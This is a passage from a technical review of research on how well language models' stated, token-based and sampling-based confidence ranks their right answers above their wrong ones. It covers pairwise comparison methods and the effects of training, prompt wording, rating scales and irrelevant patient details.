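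The ratings and the probabilities barely correlated, although they were about equally useful for finding errors, so they probably identified partly different errors. The format of the rating also affected its level much more than its usefulness. When Llama3-70B gave verbal labels instead of numbers, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.09, but F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

### Stated confidence or sampling agreement

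Sampling agreement takes more computation than the other signals, but for small models it can be worth it. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics, drawing ten answers to each question. The signals looked about equally good by ECE, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for sampling agreement and 0.037 for a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

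Those three figures come from different sets of questions because not every signal was usable for every model and task. All three signals were available for 842 questions, about 605 of which were answered wrongly. On these questions, sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and the probe's resolution was between the two. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 after calibration.

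The results differ for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks containing about 13,600 questions. The researchers drew ten answers to each question, each with a stated confidence, and then repeatedly picked one, two, five or eight of the ten to see how the results changed with fewer answers.

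With several answers, they took the most common one as the model's answer and averaged the confidence numbers attached to it. They also tried a mix, the plain average of stated confidence and sampling agreement. The table shows the AUROC for each group of tasks, averaged over tasks and models:

| Signal and number of samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
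| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sampling agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Sampling agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mix, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mix, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A single stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement between two samples and, on average, still ranked them better than agreement among eight. Combining stated confidence with agreement at two samples worked better than either signal alone at eight. Much of this is because two samples can only agree, which scores 1, or disagree, which scores 0.5, so agreement alone sorts the questions into two large groups of ties. In the combined score, stated confidence breaks those ties, but it can move a question past one in the other group only if their stated confidences differ by more than 0.5.

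Some subjects differed from the average. On law questions, agreement was ahead of stated confidence throughout, and at eight samples it scored 0.668 against 0.594. In physics and engineering, agreement was slightly ahead by eight samples. It did much better on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that set has only 60 problems, and one model's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Del and colleagues chose not to measure calibration, because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and agreement is too coarse to serve as a probability.

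The number of samples can't explain why agreement did so well for Ghosh and colleagues and trailed here, since ten is close to eight. Reasoning may be part of the explanation. Del and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort and compared the signals using equal numbers of tokens. Agreement ranked answers much worse at high effort, while stated confidence ranked them about as well at both levels. In a long chain of thought, a model may try and discard several solutions before it answers, so less of its doubt shows up as variation between runs. But this comparison covers only one model on three subjects, and the Qwen2.5 models were also much weaker than the reasoning models.

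Sampling agreement ranked answers only moderately well for two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested them on medical exam questions, graduate-level science questions and MMLU-Pro. With eight samples, the median AUROC over the six pairings of model and question set was 0.71. The researchers reached 0.78 with four samples by combining stated confidence with another model's judgment of whether the candidate answers were likely to include the right one, and a measure of how close the reasoning text was in meaning to each candidate.

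In a wider test with 18 combinations, the judgment about the candidates added information in all 18, the closeness measure in 16, and stated confidence in only six. This is consistent with the findings of Del and colleagues, who combined stated confidence only with agreement. Stated confidence can rank answers well by itself and still add little to signals that already contain the same information.

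The highest figures for stated confidence come from trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 TriviaQA questions. Each model gave an answer with a stated confidence and was then asked, in a second request, how likely that answer was to be right. Three further samples provided the agreement score.

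| Signal | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | DeepSeek Flash, ECE | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Stated on a second request | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of first and third rows | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

In response to the second request, DeepSeek's confidence averaged 78%, 13 points below its accuracy of 91%. It still usually gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones (AUROC 0.920).

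These figures are based on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. If one of DeepSeek's mistakes moved from below all the right answers to above all of them, AUROC would drop by a ninth, or 0.11. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is larger than that, but most of the differences among the other rows are smaller. The apparent benefit of averaging for DeepSeek could easily be chance.

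### When every sample repeats the same mistake

All three additional samples repeated the same mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The shared mistakes included naming the wrong boxer and giving a wrong origin for the ambulance. Sampling again varies the wording, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

Such errors put a limit on what sampling agreement can achieve. A wrong answer with unanimous support has the highest possible score, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share *u* of the errors is unanimous, then

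AUROC ≤ 1 − *u*/2

For DeepSeek, *u* is 4/9 and the limit is 0.778. The measured AUROC was 0.765, so the shared mistakes account for nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. For Claude, the limit is 0.875, well above the measured 0.790, so its agreement scores had other weaknesses too.

More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it always repeats the same mistake, that mistake stays tied for the top rank regardless of the number of samples, and a rule that accepts only unanimous answers will accept it. Stated confidence can still separate some of these mistakes from right answers. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.956 means that each of its nine errors, including the unanimous ones, ranked below at least 60% of the right answers, counting ties as half.

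### Tests in which stated confidence barely ranks at all

Tests on medical questions have produced some of the weakest results for stated confidence. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots on 107 new questions written by neurologists. Each chatbot answered every question in a fresh chat and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from −0.09 to 0.18 across the chatbots, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate, with 84.1% right and only 17 errors, but had the lowest correlation, −0.09.

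With 17 errors, the test can't distinguish a weak ranking from no ranking, but it could have detected a strong one. At ChatGPT-5's accuracy, an AUROC of 0.9 would have produced a correlation of at least about 0.5. Stated confidence therefore ranked answers less well here than it did on trivia. The five-point scale may be partly responsible, since it leaves many answers tied.

*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* reports a second medical result, on images of bowel tissue. The confidence that a model stated in a single query ranked its right answers above its wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.4975 (interval 0.494 to 0.501).

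A larger test had enough errors to show how well models rank their right answers above their wrong ones on ordinary medical questions, but it measured only how closely confidence matched accuracy. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model made about 180 to 310 errors. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, and had an ECE of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, and was 88.6% accurate.

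These calibration figures don't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. A model that always stated 100% would have an ECE equal to its error rate. For Gemini 2.5, which was right 90.4% of the time, that would be 0.096, and its actual ECE was 0.094. GPT-4o would have had 0.143 and actually had 0.127. Claude's ECE was 0.060, much better than the 0.114 it would have had by always stating 100%, but always stating 89% would have given it an even lower ECE.

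Medicine itself is unlikely to be the main problem, since Del and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.70 for a single stated number and 0.76 for the mix at two samples on the 818 health questions in their tests. Results are also weak elsewhere. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over several models and question sets, for models without special training in judging their own accuracy. A ranking that worked in one published test may not work with another model, question format and way of asking, so it is safer for developers to check it on a few hundred of their own graded answers, provided the set includes enough errors.

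### Asking which of two answers is surer

Many of these problems come from ties, which Shrivastava and colleagues tried to avoid by having models compare answers instead of rating them. The comparison prompt doesn't offer a tie as an option, and a model doesn't have to choose between a rating of 85% and one of 90%.

The model first answers every question in a set. For each question, a program then picks another at random, shows the model both questions with the answers it gave, and asks which one it is more confident it answered correctly. The program repeats this with other randomly chosen questions, up to 15 times per question. Some of the model's choices contradict each other, and it never compares most of the possible pairs.

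Finding the order that best fits such a list is computationally very hard in general. The researchers used approximate methods from competitive games, with questions as the players. In the Elo system, known from chess, every question starts with the same score, here 1,000. The predicted chance that question *i* beats question *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*)/*K*</sup>)

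where *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* are the two scores and *K* is a constant, 400 by default. The exponent contains the opponent's score minus the question's own, so a higher score gives a better chance. (The formula in the paper's main text has the two scores the wrong way round, but its algorithm has them right.)

After each comparison, the winner gains *K* times its predicted probability of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. Two new questions each have a 50% chance of winning, so the winner moves to 1,200 and the loser to 800. If the winner then meets another new question, its predicted chance of winning is 76%. A second win would add only 96 points, but a loss would subtract 304 because it would be more surprising.

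Elo updates the scores one comparison at a time, while the Bradley-Terry model fits them to all the comparisons at once. In Bradley-Terry, the chance that question *i* beats question *j* is *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*), where *s* is a question's score. The scores fit best when every question's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose a model compares its answers to three questions, A, B and C. It is surer of A than of B, surer of B than of C, and surer of A than of C. But when the pair A and C comes up a second time, it picks C. A then has two wins, and B and C have one each. Only the ratios between scores matter, so B's score can be fixed at 1. The best-fitting scores are:

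| Question | Score | Expected wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.52 | 0.60 against B + 1.40 in two meetings with C = 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 against A + 0.60 against C = 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.40 against B + 0.60 in two meetings with A = 1 | 1 |

A and C each beat the other once, so A ranks above C only because A beat B and B beat C. The fitted chance that A beats C in another comparison is 1.52/(1.52 + 0.66), or about 70%. C's win over A brought the scores closer together but didn't change their order.

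Without that result, A would have won every comparison, and the fit would keep improving as A's score grew without limit. Shrivastava and colleagues added a penalty on extreme scores, which prevents this. They also tried TrueSkill, a method related to Elo that tracks the uncertainty in each score. The three methods gave similar results.

### What the comparisons gain and cost

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the procedure on five models that were current in 2024, using 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tasks. They compared it with two baselines. The first was a single rating from 0 to 1. The second, which they call self-consistency, combined 15 answers and their ratings into one answer and one score, so it resembles the mix of agreement and stated confidence more than it resembles agreement alone.

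Their main measure was the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. The comparisons improved it by an average of 3.5 percentage points over single ratings and 1.7 over self-consistency. The table gives this selective accuracy and the AUROC, using TrueSkill for the comparisons:

| Model | Selective accuracy: rating / self-consistency / comparisons | AUROC: rating / self-consistency / comparisons |
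|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 / 0.774 / 0.823 | 0.575 / 0.774 / 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 / 0.813 / 0.823 | 0.642 / 0.730 / 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 / 0.811 / 0.818 | 0.627 / 0.700 / 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 / 0.854 / 0.871 | 0.698 / 0.774 / 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 / 0.865 / 0.864 | 0.685 / 0.726 / 0.713 |

The comparisons beat single ratings in every row and on both measures, so that advantage is solid. Their advantage over self-consistency is much less solid. In selective accuracy, more than half of it comes from Llama, and self-consistency was slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By AUROC, the comparisons beat self-consistency for only two of the five models, and without Llama their average would be a little lower than self-consistency's. The two measures can disagree because selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and self-consistency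 can change the answers.

Comparisons helped most on science and mathematics. On college chemistry, Llama's selective accuracy was 0.751 with comparisons and 0.486 with self-consistency. Self-consistency tended to do better on commonsense questions.

Part of the ranking reflects the difficulty of the questions. When GPT-4o judged which of two questions was harder without seeing its answers, its selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only about two points below that of single ratings made with the answers visible. Asking the model to explain its choice didn't help. It sometimes invented evidence for both answers, and average selective accuracy fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%.

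With 15 comparisons per question, a set of 250 questions needs 3,750 additional requests, each containing two questions and two answers. Fewer comparisons can be enough, as with GPT-4o, where the method's lead over self-consistency at an equal number of requests was 0.9 points with five comparisons per question and 1.8 with either ten or 15. For Llama, the lead grew from 2.2 points with five comparisons to 3.2 with ten and 4.9 with 15. The method also needs a pool of questions to compare, so it suits a developer or an overseer with a log better than a user with one question.

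### Later tests of pairwise comparison

The nearest thing to a replication has mixed results. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used both single ratings and comparisons with GPT-4.1-mini. They counted how often the model picked the question it then got right, among pairs with one right and one wrong answer. That share has the same meaning as an AUROC, so the two columns on the right are comparable:

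| Questions | ECE of single ratings | AUROC of single ratings | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparison did better than single ratings on four of the six sets, by a wide margin in mathematics and law, and worse on medicine and misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular false answers, the model picked the right question slightly less often than chance. A model about to repeat a popular false answer may judge the question easy. ECE is a poor guide to how well either method ranks answers. Single ratings ranked answers best on trivia, although their ECE there was four times as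 high as on TruthfulQA.

This procedure differed from the original in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini chose between the questions before answering them, so it couldn't inspect its answers, and Steyvers and colleagues scored single comparisons without combining many of them into a ranking. Either difference could have made comparison look worse. Steyvers and colleagues also found that training the model on one of the two tasks did not reliably improve its performance on the other, which suggests that rating one answer and comparing two are partly separate skills.

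*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) applies pairwise comparison to programming questions in 37 languages and uses Elo and TrueSkill to turn the comparisons into scores. It relies on earlier work for the claim that this method is better and doesn't test it again. To measure overconfidence, it rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts each model's accuracy from them. This step is doubtful because rescaling gives the lowest-ranked question a 0 and the highest-ranked a 1 no matter how many questions the model got right.

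Neither paper repeats the full procedure with newer models. The original gains were largest for Llama 3.1 405B, whose single ratings had an AUROC of only 0.575. A model whose ratings already reach 0.95 on trivia has little room to improve there. Comparisons might still be worth the extra computation on tasks like the neurology questions, where ratings ranked answers no better than chance.

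## What changes the level of confidence, and whether the order survives

If the level of a model's confidence is only a matter of style, anything that raises or lowers it should leave the ranking of its answers unchanged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions in a task with images, and 53% were correct. Its token confidence averaged 0.973, while the confidence it stated when asked averaged 0.547. The AUROC was almost the same for both, at 0.644 for token confidence and 0.648 for stated confidence.

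Equal AUROCs don't prove that the two rankings are the same, since each could rank different answers wrongly. The comparison is also between two signals, not between two styles of expressing one signal. A stricter test changes a single influence, such as the model's training or the wording of a prompt, and measures both the level and the order of confidence before and after, but many studies measured only the level.

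### Training that makes models sound surer

Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to act as an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. In preference training, annotators pick the better of two responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The assistant then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

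In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of overconfident language in this process. They gave an open reward model questions about capital cities and the opening words of a response. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. The responses stopped before naming a city, so the penalty for hedging couldn't depend on whether the doubt was justified.

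The annotators' own bias was much smaller. In the datasets used to train that reward model, 5.02% of rejected responses contained a hedge, compared with 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases that stressed certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the annotators were biased against hedging but not in favor of certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they stressed certainty, while the preference-trained versions did the opposite.

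Nine models from 2023 answered 284 four-option exam questions under 49 prompts, most of which asked them to express how certain they were. Some order remained, as the models were right in 53% of the answers that stressed certainty and 32% of the hedged ones. But these figures combine all nine models, and two of the smaller ones hedged more than they stressed certainty, so part of the gap may only reflect weaker models hedging more. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the gap before and after preference training, so their results show a change in the level of confidence but not whether the training affected the order.

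Later studies confirm the change of level in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The effect varied widely between models. With both changes, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B.

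*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an even larger relative increase in ECE on 22,267 factual questions, from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The base models made most of their errors at low confidence, but after further training many errors had a confidence of at least 95%. ECE can't show whether these errors are now mixed in with the right answers or still have slightly lower confidence.

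Instruction tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that sorted users' requests by purpose. Among the eight pairs of base and tuned models that could be compared, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after tuning in five and lower in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.066. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe found that tuning consistently raised the confidence of three models while their accuracy changed little.

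Even the direction of the effect can depend on how researchers calculate token confidence. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares BioMistral, a model adapted to biomedical text, with an instruction-tuned model. When the score was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, BioMistral was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.117 against the tuned model's 0.270. When the score was their average, the tuned model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.041 against BioMistral's 0.259. All of these results concern the level of confidence.

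*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also measured the order. It found that instruction tuning made both model families it tested, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, more certain about programs that failed their tests. But tuning improved DeepSeek-Coder's ranking. Before tuning, it tended to be more certain about failing programs than about working ones. Afterwards its AUROC was about 0.57, which is still little better than chance.

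### Whose answer the model is rating

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who seems to have written the answer. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage, 27 when they chose a verbal label, and 16 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability that the model would reply "true".

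The bias varied between models. With stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 was 11 points more confident in answers that appeared to be its own. The models also rated all four options of each question, one at a time. Only one option could be right, but the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

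The paper measures this effect with confidence, ECE and the Brier score, so the effect on order remains uncertain. One of its plots suggests that the shift was uneven. Some wrong answers had a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they seemed to come from the model. Right answers that were already near 100% could not rise as much, so the gap between them and those wrong answers must have shrunk.

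The bias matters most when someone asks a model to choose between its own answer and a colleague's, because an 18-point bonus could easily decide the choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's, which reduced overconfidence and would also let the model compare the two answers on equal terms.

### Scales and round numbers

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested how far models' tendency to repeat a few round numbers when stating confidence depends on the scale. Six models gave their confidence on exam questions, school mathematics and popular misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and 85% of those answers were right. The models' stated confidence was better at ranking right answers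 above wrong ones than at matching how often they were right, with AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

The researchers then changed the ends of the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model should use numbers near 60 for its least certain answers, but the models mostly stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3% of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies were well outside the permitted range. Models therefore give numbers such as 95 partly out of habit, even when a new scale changes what those numbers mean.

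The scale's effect on the order is less clear. Dai and Wang measured GPT-5.2's M-ratio, which is meant to show how much of the available evidence the confidence ratings reflect. It was 0.92 on the usual scale, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 0.69 on a scale from 60 to 100. All the models did better with 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100.

However, the M-ratio calculation splits confidence into "high" and "low" at 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. If a model habitually gives 95, that is above the 90% mark on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 87.5% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100. The M-ratio can therefore change even when a model writes exactly the same numbers for the same answers. Dai and Wang also calculate both parts of the ratio from the same confidence scores, a practice Cacioli criticised. Comparing AUROC across the scales would avoid both problems. A developer can easily try a scale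 from 0 to 20, but the evidence so far that it improves the ranking is weak.

### Phrases that sound confident or hesitant

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me double-check" before they answer. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases of one to five words that predicted high token confidence in the final answer. In a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, these phrases included "maybe" and "perhaps", which a reader would take as signs of doubt. "Double check" was associated with lower confidence.

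To test whether the phrases affected confidence, the researchers told nine models to avoid the five phrases that predicted it most strongly. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after this instruction:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 → 0.318 | 0.502 → 0.510 | 0.627 → 0.630 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 → 0.079 | 0.691 → 0.528 | 0.620 → 0.251 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 → 0.166 | 0.604 → 0.566 | 0.759 → 0.826 |
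| Nemotron | 0.415 → 0.334 | 0.517 → 0.637 | 0.510 → 0.553 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 → 0.194 | 0.562 → 0.689 | 0.795 → 0.734 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 → 0.191 | 0.532 → 0.546 | 0.783 → 0.795 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 → 0.146 | 0.733 → 0.599 | 0.382 → 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 → 0.205 | 0.587 → 0.777 | 0.274 → 0.501 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 → 0.128 | 0.509 → 0.711 | 0.660 → 0.654 |

ECE fell for seven of the nine models, while AUROC rose for six and fell for three. R1 Llama had one of the largest improvements in ECE, but its accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing and its confidence became nearly useless for ranking, which a developer who looked only at ECE would have missed.

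The phrases themselves may not be why ECE fell. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to use the same phrases, which should have made overconfidence worse, ECE again fell for five of the nine models. Both instructions also led the models to write new reasoning and often different answers, so the changes in AUROC don't show how the ranking of a fixed set of answers would change.

Hedges in the final text can also be there only for tone. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by language models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other writers. The models' essays had twice the density of phrases that sounded hesitant without tying the doubt to any evidence. The prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably encouraged such phrases. Nobody graded the claims as right or wrong, so the result is only about the level of confidence expressed.

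Decorative hedges would make the order less reliable if a model added them at random. Suppose a model hedges 60% of its wrong claims and 20% of its right ones. With only two levels of confidence, hedged and unhedged, its AUROC is 0.70. If it then adds a decorative hedge to a random half of its unhedged claims, it hedges 80% of the wrong claims and 60% of the right ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.60.

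### When the prompt changes the order

Some changes to a prompt affect almost only the level of confidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It measures a model's readiness to give one of the two answers and its ability to tell the texts apart (d′) in the same units. For the base version of Qwen3 8B, raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted readiness by 1.73 and d′ by only 0.04.

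The strongest evidence that the ranking of answers by confidence can change, and not just the level of confidence, comes from *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026). A new prompt usually produces new answers, which makes it hard to tell whether the ranking changed because of the confidence or the answers. Kim and Kang avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

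Each model answered every question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right. They then put the same answer after different texts and calculated its token confidence in each case, corrected for length. Only the text before the answer changed:

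| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's turn | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the assistant's | 0.549 |
| As above, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.757 |

Between the first row and the last, average token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732. AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the ranking of the answers must have changed too. Stated confidence stayed fixed, with an AUROC of 0.702, so on average it ranked the answers better than token confidence did after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. A reversal of this kind was statistically significant in eight of the 20 settings.

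Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give a short guess. Kim and Kang don't attribute the change to any single part of the prompt, but a likely explanation is that a chatbot asked a bare question may start a full sentence instead of giving just a name. The probability of the name is then the chance of a short reply multiplied by the chance of that name in a short reply. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.9 for one question, and 0.7 and 0.6 for another. The token confidence is 0.27 for the first answer and 0.42 for the second, although the first name is more probable within short replies. An instruction to reply briefly brings the chance of a short reply close to 1 for both questions, so the confidences become about 0.9 and 0.6 and their order reverses.

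Two other results fit this explanation. The change in AUROC was less consistent in base models, which haven't learned to reply like a chatbot. It averaged only 0.043 when the questions were multiple choice and every prompt asked for a letter.

The challenge is therefore serious but limited. The difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence changed by only 0.050 on average between the prompt that asked only for a short guess and the one that also asked for a probability, and no reversal was clear enough to confirm. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the shift from the bare question. A developer who uses token confidence should calculate it under the prompt that produced the answers and test the ranking under that same prompt, because a ranking that mixes scores from different prompts is much harder to justify.

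Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by supplying an answer and having the model write only the probability. Each supplied answer was either correct or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. On average, the model gave the correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher. It was more confident in the correct answer in 32% of pairs, equally confident in both in 46%, and more confident in the wrong one in 22%. Counting ties as half, it ranked the pair correctly 55% of the time. This is harder than ranking answers to different questions, because the model can't rely on differences in question difficulty.

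The wording of a correct answer could affect confidence more than its correctness did. On TriviaQA, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative. They also used the standard form much more often in their own answers. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt didn't identify who had written the answers, so in preferring its own, the model may simply have been repeating its mistake.

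### Irrelevant details about a patient

Adding a sentence that is irrelevant to the answer can also affect the ranking. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine models 2,364 US medical licensing questions, then added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The confidence score was a form of sampling agreement, equal to 1 if all ten answers matched and 0 if they were spread evenly over the four options.

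The largest effects were on OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model. When the added sentence said that the patient identified as homosexual, the model's accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, its average confidence by 5.5 points and its AUROC from 0.901 to 0.869. Adding a religion as well brought the total drop in AUROC to as much as 0.037. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sentence about homosexuality lowered AUROC from 0.860 to 0.838.

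Other models reacted differently. GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.801 with no added sentence and rose with every addition, the most (0.037) when the sentence said the patient identified as heterosexual. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, hardly changed. Testoni and Calixto, unlike Kim and Kang, let the answers change with the prompt, so a lower AUROC may reflect new mistakes as well as changes in how the model ranks its answers by confidence. In one test without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed kidney failure to liver disease. When the prompt added that the patient was homosexual, the model switched to a kidney disease associated with HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

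### How two good rankings can make a bad one

Even when an influence leaves the order intact within each group of questions, it can ruin the order across groups. Suppose a model answers five history questions in a bold style and five chemistry questions in a cautious one, with these confidence scores:

| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 |
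| Chemistry | 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.50 |

Within each group, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so both AUROCs are 1. The combined list has five right and five wrong answers, which form 25 pairs. The right history answer ranks above all five wrong answers, but each of the four right chemistry answers ranks above only the wrong chemistry answer. Nine of the 25 pairs are therefore in the correct order, giving an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance. Someone who accepted the five most confident answers would get one right and four wrong.

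Subtracting 0.30 from every history score repairs the ranking. The right answers then score from 0.64 to 0.70, and the highest wrong one scores 0.60. This correction changes only the level of each group, but finding it requires graded answers from both. A user who knows only that the model ranks answers well within history and within chemistry can't combine the two lists.

Pooling can also make a ranking look better than it is, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) checks for this problem in one model. The model's overall AUROC was 0.876, but the prompt format affected its confidence. After adjusting for the format and for the strength and quality of the evidence in each case, confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers. These factors therefore didn't explain the whole result,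 though the model made few errors.

Questions can also be grouped by something other than subject area, such as a patient's sexual orientation. When Testoni and Calixto told GPT-4.1-mini that a patient identified as homosexual, its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and its average confidence by only 0.1. A hospital that ranked all its cases by this model's confidence would be no more likely to review these patients' cases, even though the model made more mistakes on them.

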